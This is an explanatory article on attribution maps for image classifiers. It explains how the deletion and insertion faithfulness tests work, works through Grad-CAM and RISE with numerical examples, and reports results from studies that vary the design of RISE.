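# Comparing Grad-CAM, RISE, extremal perturbation and FGVis on faithfulness benchmarks for image classifiers

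## What are attribution maps, and how do deletion and insertion test them?

An attribution map is an array that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one prediction of an image classifier. Laid over the photograph as a heatmap, it shows the estimated location of the evidence for a label such as "goldfish". Different methods often mark different parts of the same photograph, so researchers need a way to decide which map to believe. They usually use a pair of tests, deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed in *RISE* alongside their own mapping method. Deletion removes pixels from the image in the order the map gives, and insertion restores them in that order. Both record the classifier's confidence along the way. The tests are still standard eight years later, and Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*,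 even train a network to produce maps that do well on them.

### The classifiers

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one number for each class it can recognise. These raw numbers are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax function, rescales them so that they lie between zero and one and sum to one. For a class $c$ with logit $z_c$, the softmax probability is

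$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all classes. The denominator matters for what follows, because it ties every class to every other. Take three classes with made-up logits of 5, 3 and 1. The first has a probability of 0.87. Now suppose some change to the image lifts the second logit to 5 and leaves the first where it was: the first probability drops to 0.50, although the classifier's raw score for that class has not moved. Deletion and insertion, as Petsiuk and colleagues define them, track the probability. Other researchers, among them Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, take the logit as the classifier's output, and the two choices need not give the same curve.

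Most of the classifiers in these comparisons were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly ImageNet competition, which began in 2010 and covers hundreds of object categories and millions of images. The 2012 edition, which became the standard, has 1,000 classes, 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withhold. Attribution papers use photographs from the validation set, sometimes all of them and sometimes a sample of one or two thousand.

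Two families of network recur. The older is VGG, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). VGG16 has sixteen layers with learned weights, thirteen convolutional and three fully connected. A convolutional layer slides small filters (3 by 3 here) across its input and outputs a grid of responses, called a channel, for each filter. Five pooling steps between groups of these layers each halve the side of the grid by keeping only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block. An input image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 cells a side. The last convolutional layer comes before the fifth pooling step, so its grid is 14 by 14, with one cell for every 16 by 16 pixels. The fully connected layers then combine all positions into 1,000 logits. The network has 138 million parameters.

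ResNets came a year later. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain stacks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the deeper one had a higher error on ImageNet, 28.54 per cent against 27.94. Its error was also higher on the training images, so overfitting could not explain the difference. They then added skip connections, in which a block of layers receives an input $x$, computes some function $F(x)$, and passes on $F(x) + x$. The layers in the block need only learn a correction to their input, and where no correction helps, $F(x)$ can shrink towards zero. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 per cent. ResNets have 18, 34, 50, 101 or 152 layers, and at every depth the last convolutional grid is 7 by 7, with one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels. The network averages each channel over those 49 cells and feeds the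 averages to a single fully connected layer.

So the last convolutional grid has 196 cells in VGG16 and 49 in a ResNet. For methods that build their maps from this grid, the number of cells sets the map resolution, which is the size of the smallest region that can receive its own score. It makes no direct difference to methods that use only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

### What a map is a map of

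Gevaert and colleagues define an attribution method as a function of the classifier, the image and the output class. *RISE* gives an example in which a ResNet50 assigned some probability to "cow" as well as "sheep" for a photograph of sheep. The map for "sheep" marked the white animals, and the map for "cow" marked the black one. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest this may be because black sheep were scarce in the training data. Each map describes how one network used the photograph for one label, so the map might differ for another network.

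The four methods compute such a map in different ways. Grad-CAM sums the channels of a late convolutional layer, weighted by the gradient of the class score. RISE applies thousands of random masks to the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the classifier gives the masked image. Extremal perturbation searches for the region of a fixed area that keeps the class score highest when the rest of the image is blurred or blanked out. FGVis also optimises a mask, but pixel by pixel, and it guards against adversarial evidence, which is a change in the output caused by artefacts of the mask rather than the content of the image.

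The literature also speaks of saliency maps, importance maps and heatmaps. The differences in name carry no difference in meaning here.

### Faithful maps and sensible-looking maps

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the classifier used. Localisation is how well the map's high scores fall on the labelled object. Localisation can't stand in for faithfulness, though it is easier to measure because people can draw boxes around objects but not around what a classifier used.

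Petsiuk and colleagues use a photograph of a car on a road to show how a localisation test can penalise a faithful map. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise cars largely by the road beneath them. A faithful map of its "car" prediction would mark the road. The pointing game, a common localisation test, counts a hit if the map's highest-scoring point lies inside the box that a human annotator drew around the object, so this map would miss. A map that marked the bodywork would score a hit, even though it would misrepresent what the classifier relied on.

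*Poly-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) reports a network trained to find fractures in bone X-rays whose maps highlighted the plaster cast instead of a fracture. Anyone considering using that network would want to see the cast highlighted, because it is a warning about the network, but a localisation score computed against the fracture would penalise the map for highlighting it.

An attribution map needs to show more than where the object is, even when the image contains nothing else. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a handwritten 3. A map that covers the whole digit evenly locates it perfectly but doesn't explain the classification, because it doesn't show which strokes, or which gaps between strokes, distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 9. The empty space on the left of the digit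 is also evidence, even though it contains no ink.

Looking at the maps does not settle the matter either. Petsiuk and colleagues want to remove people from the evaluation because a network may rely on cues no person would think of. Englebert and colleagues also use deletion and insertion, but they still regard visual assessment as the gold standard and would never let a number replace it. Visual assessment can be useful, as when a human observer spotted the plaster cast. But when a map looks strange, an observer cannot tell by looking whether the fault lies with the classifier or with the map, which a test of faithfulness has to determine. Gevaert and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth, so the candidates cannot be compared with a perfect map.

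Researchers therefore tend to report the two properties side by side. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026), which still uses VGG16 and ResNet-50 for its ImageNet experiments, evaluates localisation and fidelity to the classifier separately. Researchers agree less on terminology. For example, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses "faithfulness" for one particular measure, the correlation between the importance scores and the classifier's performance as features are removed one at a time. This is much narrower than the sense used above.

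### From flipped digits to damaged photographs

Even without a ground truth to compare it with, an attribution map can be tested by altering pixels according to their scores and seeing whether the classifier responds. This idea is older than *RISE*. Bach and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, which introduced the mapping method of that name. Their digits were black and white, so altering a pixel meant flipping it to the other value. They flipped pixels in the order of their scores and tracked the prediction. In one variant, they took images of a 3, computed a map for the wrong answer "8", and flipped the pixels that the map scored as the strongest evidence against an 8. After enough flips, the classifier began to classify the 3 as an 8. This is rather good evidence that the map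 had found something the classifier relied on, and looking at the heatmap could not have provided it.

Photographs have no opposite value to flip to. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) traces how pixel flipping grew from a demonstration on digits into a procedure for comparing maps of deep networks, and the step to colour images is the work of Samek and colleagues. They cut the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by the map, and replaced the pixels in them with random values, the most relevant square first. They chose uniformly random values on purpose: a region counts as relevant if wrecking it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, not only if one clever alteration does. To even out the luck of the draw they repeated everything ten times. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image, and averaged the drop in the classifier's score over all steps and all images:

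$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ squares have been perturbed, $L$ is the total number of squares perturbed, and the angle brackets denote an average over the data set. AOPC stands for the area over the perturbation curve, so a larger value is better.

Samek and colleagues also tested a random order of squares as a control, which more studies should do. For one classifier trained on MIT Places, a data set of scenes, simple gradient maps at first beat the random order on test photographs from that data set but lost to it on photographs from another collection, SUN397. They attributed this to the SUN397 photographs being outside the range of images the network had learned from.

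Gevaert and colleagues credit this procedure as the original deletion test and treat insertion as a variant that Petsiuk and colleagues added. The credit is fair for the idea, but later papers copied the details of the version in *RISE*, which continues until the whole image has been replaced, uses a fixed replacement value instead of random ones, and measures the area under the curve. For deletion, a smaller area is better.

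### The two algorithms

The deletion test needs a classifier, an image, an attribution map for one class and a number $N$ of pixels to remove at each step. On ImageNet Petsiuk and colleagues use the class to which the classifier gives the highest probability. The procedure is then:

1. Rank all pixels by their score in the map, highest first.
2. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the probability of the class.
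3. Set the next $N$ pixels in the ranking to a constant value, run the classifier on the altered image and record the probability again.
4. Repeat step 3 until every pixel has the constant value.
5. Plot the recorded probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

That area is the deletion score. If the map ranks the important pixels first, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small.

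Insertion runs the other way:

1. Rank the pixels as before.
2. Make a heavily blurred copy of the image, run the classifier on the copy and record the probability of the class.
3. Replace the next $N$ pixels of the copy with the original ones, run the classifier and record the probability.
4. Repeat step 3 until the copy is identical to the original.
5. Take the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels restored.

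A good map makes the probability climb early, so a high insertion score is better. (The printed listing in *RISE* takes its first reading from the original image instead of the blurred one. This looks like a slip, since a curve that starts at full confidence would make no sense of the description in the text.)

With $n$ steps and recorded probabilities $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$, the trapezoid rule gives the area as

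$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

which lies between 0 and 1.

Petsiuk and colleagues do not specify $N$. Englebert and colleagues remove or restore 224 pixels at a time in 224 steps, which covers every pixel of a 224 by 224 image. Each curve therefore requires 225 runs of the classifier. Running both tests on their sample of 2,000 images takes about 900,000 runs for each mapping method on each network, not counting the computation needed to make the maps.

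The two tests are used together mainly because they examine different images. At each step, deletion gives the classifier the photograph without its top-ranked pixels, while insertion gives it those pixels with everything else degraded. Deletion roughly measures whether the model can classify the image without the marked region, and insertion whether it can do so from that region alone. Gevaert and colleagues point out that inserting the $k$ most important pixels is the same as removing all the others, provided the replacement value is the same. Insertion is therefore a deletion test that removes the least important pixels first, with its steps in reverse order.

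Some papers use the name deletion for a test that removes the least relevant pixels first. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes up to 90 per cent of the image this way, so a higher area under the curve is better in its deletion results. Applying the *RISE* convention, where a lower area is better, would reverse the ranking of the methods.

The tests also differ in less obvious ways. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) mask one cell of the low-resolution map at a time instead of a fixed number of pixels, and they divide the deletion curve by its highest value before taking the area. Gevaert and colleagues mask no more than 15 per cent of the image, because a photograph looks less like the classifier's training images as more of its pixels are removed. As a result, "deletion scores" from two papers can measure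 different quantities, even for the same method on the same network.

Under all these conventions, both tests use the map only to rank pixels. Gomez and colleagues show this by sharpening a single map in stages, from a broad glow to a few bright spots, without changing the ranking. The resulting maps look as if different methods produced them, but their deletion and insertion scores are identical. Whether a pixel's value is twice or a hundred times its neighbour's has no effect on either test, though it has a large effect on what a person takes from the map.

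### Grey for one test, blur for the other

Petsiuk and colleagues considered several ways of removing a pixel and chose a constant value for deletion and a blur for insertion, although the logic of the tests doesn't require either choice.

Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image to avoid creating spurious evidence. If insertion began with a blank canvas and the first pixels to appear happened to form an oval, the classifier could easily predict "balloon" because of an outline that the test itself had drawn. A blurred photograph has no fine detail to reveal the class, and pixels restored to it have softer edges than they would on a blank canvas. They add that the blurred start gives higher scores for every method, which is a weaker reason because higher scores do not make a test more accurate.

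For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues argue for replacing pixels with a constant value instead of blurring them. Deletion aims to lower the class probability as fast as possible, and blurring a small patch has little effect on a good network, which can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and from the coarse light and shade that survive the blur. A constant value leaves no such information inside the patch. But the balloon objection applies to grey holes in a photograph as much as to islands on a blank canvas, and they accept this problem for deletion. The probability may fall early because the evidence has gone or because the holes have begun to look like something else.

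The constant that replaces removed pixels appears to be mid-grey. The listing in *RISE* sets these pixels to zero, while *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), which runs the tests with the code that Petsiuk and colleagues released, describes them as mid-grey. The two accounts agree if zero refers to pixel values after normalisation. Networks of this kind receive images with the training set's average colour already subtracted, so zero represents that average. For ImageNet, the average is a slightly warm mid-grey, with values of 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, where 1 is full brightness.

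Møller and colleagues still follow the original pairing, with zero for deletion and blur for insertion, and call it the standard, but some papers use other replacements. Englebert and colleagues use a blur for both tests, with an 11 by 11 kernel and a standard deviation of 5. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages every score over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements, which is sensible because the choice can change which method scores better.

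### Four patches worked by hand

A toy example with invented probabilities shows how the scores are computed and how they can disagree. An image has four equal patches, A, B, C and D, and two methods have each produced a map. Map 1 ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and Map 2 ranks them C, A, B, D. The classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9 on the intact image, 0.1 on the blurred one and 0 when all four patches are grey.

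| Patches removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3125 |
| Deletion, map 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4125 |
| Insertion, map 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.5875 |
| Insertion, map 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.6875 |

For the deletion curve of map 1, the trapezoid rule averages each pair of neighbouring readings, which gives 0.7, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. These add up to 1.25. Each step covers a quarter of the image, so the area under the curve is a quarter of that sum, 0.3125. The same calculation gives the other three rows.

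Map 1 scores better on deletion (0.3125 against 0.4125), and Map 2 scores better on insertion (0.6875 against 0.5875). Both maps rank D last, so after three patches they have removed or restored the same ones and their curves meet. The difference in scores comes from the first two readings. Removing A drops the probability from 0.9 to 0.5, while removing C drops it only to 0.8, because A and B together still support the class. When patches are restored to the blurred image, C alone raises the probability to 0.6, while A alone raises it only to 0.3. Whether A or C should rank first depends on whether "importance" means how far the probability falls when a patch is removed from the full image or how far it rises when the patch is restored to the blurred one.

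Englebert and colleagues combine the tests into a single score by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, so the result is higher when a map does well on both. Map 1 scores 0.5875 − 0.3125 = 0.275 and map 2 scores 0.6875 − 0.4125 = 0.275, so they tie even though they rank different patches as most important.

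## How do Grad-CAM and RISE work?

The deletion and insertion metrics depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. Grad-CAM computes this ranking from the classifier's internal activations and gradients, which takes little more than one run of the network. RISE computes it using only the classifier's outputs, which takes thousands of runs.

### Grad-CAM: weighting the channels

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Earlier layers respond to local detail that many classes share, and any fully connected layers that follow do not preserve positions. The last convolutional layer has many channels (also called feature maps), 512 in VGG16 and 2,048 in ResNet50. One channel may respond to fur and another to wheels, and each roughly preserves where the feature appears in the image. The channels are not tied to particular classes, so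 the method has to determine which ones matter for a class such as "goldfish".

It does this with gradients. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the response of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, and $y^c$ for the logit of class $c$. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the logit changes as that one response changes. A single backward pass, which works from the logit back to the chosen layer, yields the gradients for every channel and cell. Grad-CAM then averages them over the $Z$ cells of the grid, so that each channel has one weight:

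$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero. ReLU is the name of the function that does the zeroing:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

Bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel from the nearest cells, finally enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph.

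A case with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid shows the arithmetic. Take the responses

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and weights of 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the ReLU turns it into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

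The top left cell ranks first. The top right cell scores lower because the second channel, which counts against the class, is also active there.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells probably belong to other classes in the photograph. When they left it out, the error on an ImageNet localisation test rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. The method of condensing the gradients made little difference on the same test. Taking the maximum instead of the average gave 59.96 per cent, and averaging absolute values gave 58.19, although those maps looked a bit worse. These are localisation results, so they don't establish which variant is more faithful. The ReLU also affects deletion and insertion. In the example, it raises one of the two bottom cells from −0.5 to zero, where it ties with the other, so the test program has to order them arbitrarily.

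### What the averaging throws away

A channel's gradient can differ from cell to cell. For example, more fur in the middle of the picture might raise the logit for "dog" while more fur in a corner lowers it. Grad-CAM averages these gradients into one weight per channel, so each channel's contribution to the map can only copy its pattern of responses or, if the weight is negative, invert it. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that this can make Grad-CAM highlight places the network did not use. The paper's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each response by its own gradient before adding up the channels.

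The weights in the example could have come from these gradients, which average to 0.5 and −0.25:

$$G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 1.0 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 0.4 \\ -0.5 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying cell by cell and adding the two channels gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.4 \\ 0 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now the top right cell ranks first by a wide margin. If a single fully connected layer follows the grid, this second answer is correct, because the gradients are that layer's weights and the four numbers add up to the logit, 1.2, apart from a constant. The four Grad-CAM values add up to 0.75 before the ReLU, which doesn't correspond to anything the network computed.

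In a ResNet the problem disappears. With class weights $w^c_k$ for the channel averages and a constant $b^c$, the logit is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

and the gradient is $w^c_k / Z$ in every cell. Averaging identical numbers loses nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then produce the same map, and so does CAM, the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, which reads the class weights directly. Before the ReLU, each cell's value is its exact share of the logit.

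VGG16 has three fully connected layers, so its gradients vary across the grid and describe the effect of only small changes to the responses. Draelos and Carin give no guarantee for either method on such networks. Grad-CAM is therefore exact for the last step of ResNet50 but only an approximation for VGG16, and a table of scores that lists just the method's name doesn't show this difference.

To compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the networks' averaging step. They showed paid workers pairs of maps from the ResNet-34 variant. For dogs, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger in 71 per cent of answers and the HiResCAM highlight in 14 per cent. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects (31.8 per cent against 29.1). So Grad-CAM's averaging tends to spread the highlight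 over more of the object, which helps localisation even where the network used a smaller area. Draelos and Carin also report that HiResCAM lies at a distance of exactly zero from the locations the network used, but this holds by definition for these networks, so the algebra is a better argument than the measurement.

### Why the map is coarse

Grad-CAM computes only one score for each cell of the last grid, so 196 or 49 scores must cover the 50,176 pixels of a photograph. Interpolation smooths the map but adds no information. Selvaraju and colleagues show an example where the map missed some bicycles, probably because their frames are too thin for a 14 by 14 grid. Using an earlier layer with a finer grid doesn't solve this. In VGG16, the maps localised the class less well as the layers got shallower, and in ResNets they became sharply worse at each step where the grid changes size.

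The position of a cell is also approximate. Each earlier 3 by 3 filter combines neighbouring responses, so a cell in the last grid also depends on pixels well outside the block beneath it. Even for ResNet50, then, the calculation is exact only as far as the grid, and laying the grid over the photograph relies on the usually reasonable assumption that each cell corresponds to the block beneath it.

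Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps, which record how far the class score falls when a patch covers each part of the image in turn. Over 2,510 PASCAL photographs, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Grad-CAM also scored higher than the other existing methods they tried, but 0.254 is a weak correlation.

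Occlusion is also an imperfect reference. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) point out in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* that covering one eye of a face may barely change the prediction, while covering both changes it a lot. A method that hides one patch at a time would therefore give each eye a low importance score, whereas RISE hides many patches at once.

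### RISE: importance as an average

Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the class probability one should expect, over random masks, given that the pixel is visible. Let $I$ be the image, $M$ a random mask with the value 1 where it keeps a pixel and 0 where it hides one, and $f$ the classifier's probability for the class. The importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

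where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. If $P(m)$ is the chance of drawing a particular mask $m$, this is a weighted average over all possible masks:

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_m P(m)\, m(\lambda)\, f(I \odot m)}{\sum_m P(m)\, m(\lambda)}$$

Masks that hide the pixel have $m(\lambda) = 0$ and drop out of both sums. The denominator is the chance that the pixel is visible, which equals $\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]$. There are far too many masks to try them all, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random and uses a Monte Carlo estimate, that is, an average over the sample:

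$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

RISE computes its saliency map by multiplying each mask by the probability the classifier gave the image under that mask, adding up the results, and dividing by the expected number of masks in which a pixel is visible.

Suppose an image has four patches and RISE draws four masks.

| Patches kept | Class probability |
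|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 |
| A and C | 0.6 |
| B and D | 0.2 |
| C and D | 0.1 |

Each patch is visible in two masks, so its score is the mean of two probabilities. From highest to lowest, the scores are (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 for A, (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5 for B, (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35 for C and (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15 for D.

If masks keep or hide each region independently, a region with no influence has an expected score equal to the classifier's average probability over all masks, not zero. Only differences between regions' scores are therefore informative. That is enough for deletion and insertion, but it is easy to forget when looking at a heatmap.

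### How RISE makes its masks

Masks that switched single pixels on and off would fail for two reasons. Scattered changes to individual pixels can shift a classifier's output in ways that have little to do with what the picture shows, and 50,176 pixels allow $2^{50176}$ different masks, which no sample could cover. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore build each mask from a coarse grid:

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, with a probability of 0.5 that a cell is 1 (kept).
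2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation. Each cell becomes a square of 32 by 32 pixels with soft edges.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, which shifts the grid by up to one cell in each direction.

Multiplying the image by the mask dims the hidden areas towards mid-grey. The mask's soft edges avoid sharp outlines that the classifier might mistake for objects, but they also give the mask values between 0 and 1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that RISE's score is the mean prediction with the pixel visible only if these intermediate values are ignored. The random shift varies the position of the cell borders, so the finished map changes smoothly instead of in blocks. The map still can't show detail much smaller than a cell. The cells are 32 pixels wide, which is the same as in a ResNet's last grid and twice as wide as in VGG16's.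 So RISE is no finer than Grad-CAM, even though it produces a value for every pixel.

A 7 by 7 grid still allows about 560 trillion mask patterns. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by trial.

### Noise and misplaced credit

Petsiuk and colleagues show failure cases in which RISE finds the important features but also leaves bright blotches on the background. They attribute the blotches partly to the limited number of masks and say that photographs with objects of varying sizes are especially prone to them.

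The four-patch example shows how a small sample misleads. The sample left out two pairs, A with D and B with C. Suppose they would have scored 0.6 and 0.2. With all six pairs, the scores become 0.67 for A, 0.4 for B, and 0.3 for both C and D. D's score has doubled and now equals C's, although the classifier hasn't changed.

The formula has a second source of noise because it divides by the expected number of times a pixel appears, not the actual number. A pixel that happens to be visible in more masks than its neighbours gets a higher score for that reason alone. With on-off masks and a classifier that always returned the same probability, scores would scatter around that probability with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its value, or 1.6 per cent at 4,000 masks. This noise is negligible next to a strong feature but large enough to reorder the pixels in a flat background.

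How much this matters depends on the measure. In *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) tested RISE on ResNet50 with increasing numbers of masks. For 142 ImageNet photographs with a single object, the average deletion score improved from 0.125 at 100 masks to 0.098 at 1,000 and 0.091 at 4,000, and the average insertion score improved from 0.616 to 0.661 and 0.670. About four fifths of the improvement in each score came by 1,000 masks. Separate runs with 8,000 masks produced maps that looked nearly identical, with a structural similarity (a measure of visual likeness) of 0.9996 out of 1.

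*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports much slower convergence. The rank correlation between a RISE map and a reference map from 10,000 masks was 0.65 after 1,000 masks and only 0.73 after 7,000. Both findings can be true because two maps can look the same even when thousands of background pixels with almost equal scores are ranked differently, which lowers the rank correlation. The area under a deletion curve depends mostly on the highest-ranked pixels, whose ranks stabilize early.

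More masks reduce the noise, but Sakowicz describes two effects that come from masking several regions together. In the first, which he calls feature slicing, the border of a mask cell cuts through a feature and makes both halves harder to recognise. When he used fixed cells on a photograph of several goldfish and moved a border across the highest-scoring fish, a different fish scored highest. RISE's random shifts reduce this effect by moving the borders.

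The other effect is saliency misattribution, in which an empty region scores higher because it was visible together with an important one. The effect shrinks as more masks are sampled and is worse when masks hide less. As Sakowicz raised the keep probability towards 0.9 for a picture of a dog and a cat, the "dog" score of a region containing neither animal got closer to that of the dog's region. The score of the cat's region did not, because RISE uses the softmax probability, and a visible cat lowered the probability of "dog".

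This dependence on other classes can produce odd maps. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, RISE ranked the dog's eyes and snout among the least important parts when its masks had a high keep probability. These features also raised the probabilities of "Shih-Tzu" and "pug", two other short-faced breeds, so showing them lowered the probability of "bull mastiff". RISE did not rank the face this low when the masks hid more of the image. Grad-CAM avoids the softmax's competition between classes because it starts from the logit, though a channel shared between breeds can still have a negative weight.

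### Changing the parts of RISE

RISE combines several choices that have no necessary connection: the regions, the keep probability, the smoothing, the number of masks and the formula that turns probabilities into scores. Sakowicz varied the grid and the keep probability on 200 random ImageNet photographs, with ResNet50 and 4,000 masks. The scores for RISE were:

| Grid | Deletion, keep 0.25 | Deletion, keep 0.5 | Insertion, keep 0.25 | Insertion, keep 0.5 |
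|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0.1120 | 0.1257 | 0.6295 | 0.6284 |
| 5 by 5 | 0.1006 | 0.1101 | 0.6405 | 0.6427 |
| 7 by 7 | 0.0939 | 0.0985 | 0.6476 | 0.6575 |
| 9 by 9 | 0.0898 | 0.0928 | 0.6464 | 0.6611 |

Finer grids scored better in almost every comparison, but Sakowicz warns that grids finer than about 12 by 12 give noisy maps unless one uses more than 10,000 masks. A keep probability of 0.25, which hides three quarters of the image, gave better deletion scores on every grid, while 0.5 gave better insertion scores on all but the coarsest. The default of a 7 by 7 grid and a keep probability of 0.5 is a sensible compromise, but someone who cared only about deletion would choose different settings.

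He also replaced the square cells with random polygons and repeated the comparison on all 50,000 validation images, matching the smoothing to the original as closely as possible. Deletion scores improved by about 7 per cent on ResNet50 and 8 per cent on VGG16, and insertion scores by about 1 per cent on both, but accuracy in the pointing game fell slightly. In a separate search over many settings, the strength of the blur on the mask edges made more difference than the polygons did, but that search used only two photographs, so it is weak evidence at best. The original method doesn't set the blur separately, because bilinear interpolation ties it to the size of the cells.

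In the broadest ablation, *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested over 300 combinations of the method's parts and their alternatives. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16, ResNet50 and the older AlexNet, which took close to a billion runs of the classifiers. They scored each combination by insertion minus deletion, so higher is better, and used the image's mean colour as the replacement value in both tests.

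For the formula that RISE uses, the averages over all sampling schemes were as follows, in per cent:

| Regions and smoothing | One score per region | A score for each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 grid, bilinear | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| 7 by 7 grid, Gaussian blur | 15.8 | 17.8 |
| Superpixels, Gaussian blur | 18.0 | 18.8 |

Superpixels are irregular regions of pixels grouped by colour and position, here about 49 per image to match the grid. They scored better than squares in both columns. The type of smoothing made practically no difference on the grid. Using the soft masks again to blend the scores of neighbouring regions into a score for each pixel, as RISE does, did help.

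Sampling had a larger effect than any of this. With random masks, the same formula scored 16.0 at 50 masks, 22.9 at 400 and 25.6 at the original 4,000 or 8,000. A scheme that first hides or keeps one region, then two, and so on, scored 15.0 at 400 masks, compared with 22.9 for random masks.

The formula, which papers in this field usually present as the main contribution, mattered least when there were many random masks. Averaging the probabilities, as RISE does, gave 25.6. Fitting a linear model to them, as LIME does, gave 25.8, and SHAP, which weights the fit to approximate a fair division of credit among regions, gave 24.0. The formulas differ more with few masks, and with 50 random ones LIME and SHAP fell to 6.8. Segmentation and smoothing together matter more than the choice of method, as Pihlgren and Främling's title claims, but not always by a large margin. With a score for each pixel,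 switching from squares to superpixels added 1.0 point for RISE's formula, while the formulas differed by about 1.3 points on average, excluding one that ran only with the simplest sampling. The study left out the random shift because the other formulas cannot use it, so it did not measure how much the shift contributes to RISE.

### One backward pass or thousands of forward passes

Grad-CAM requires the network's weights, a convolutional layer and the ability to compute gradients. RISE requires only the ability to submit images and read the output probabilities, so it can produce saliency maps for a classifier offered through a web service. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) therefore uses RISE as a control. If a method that relies on a network's internals does no better than RISE, access to those internals has not improved faithfulness.

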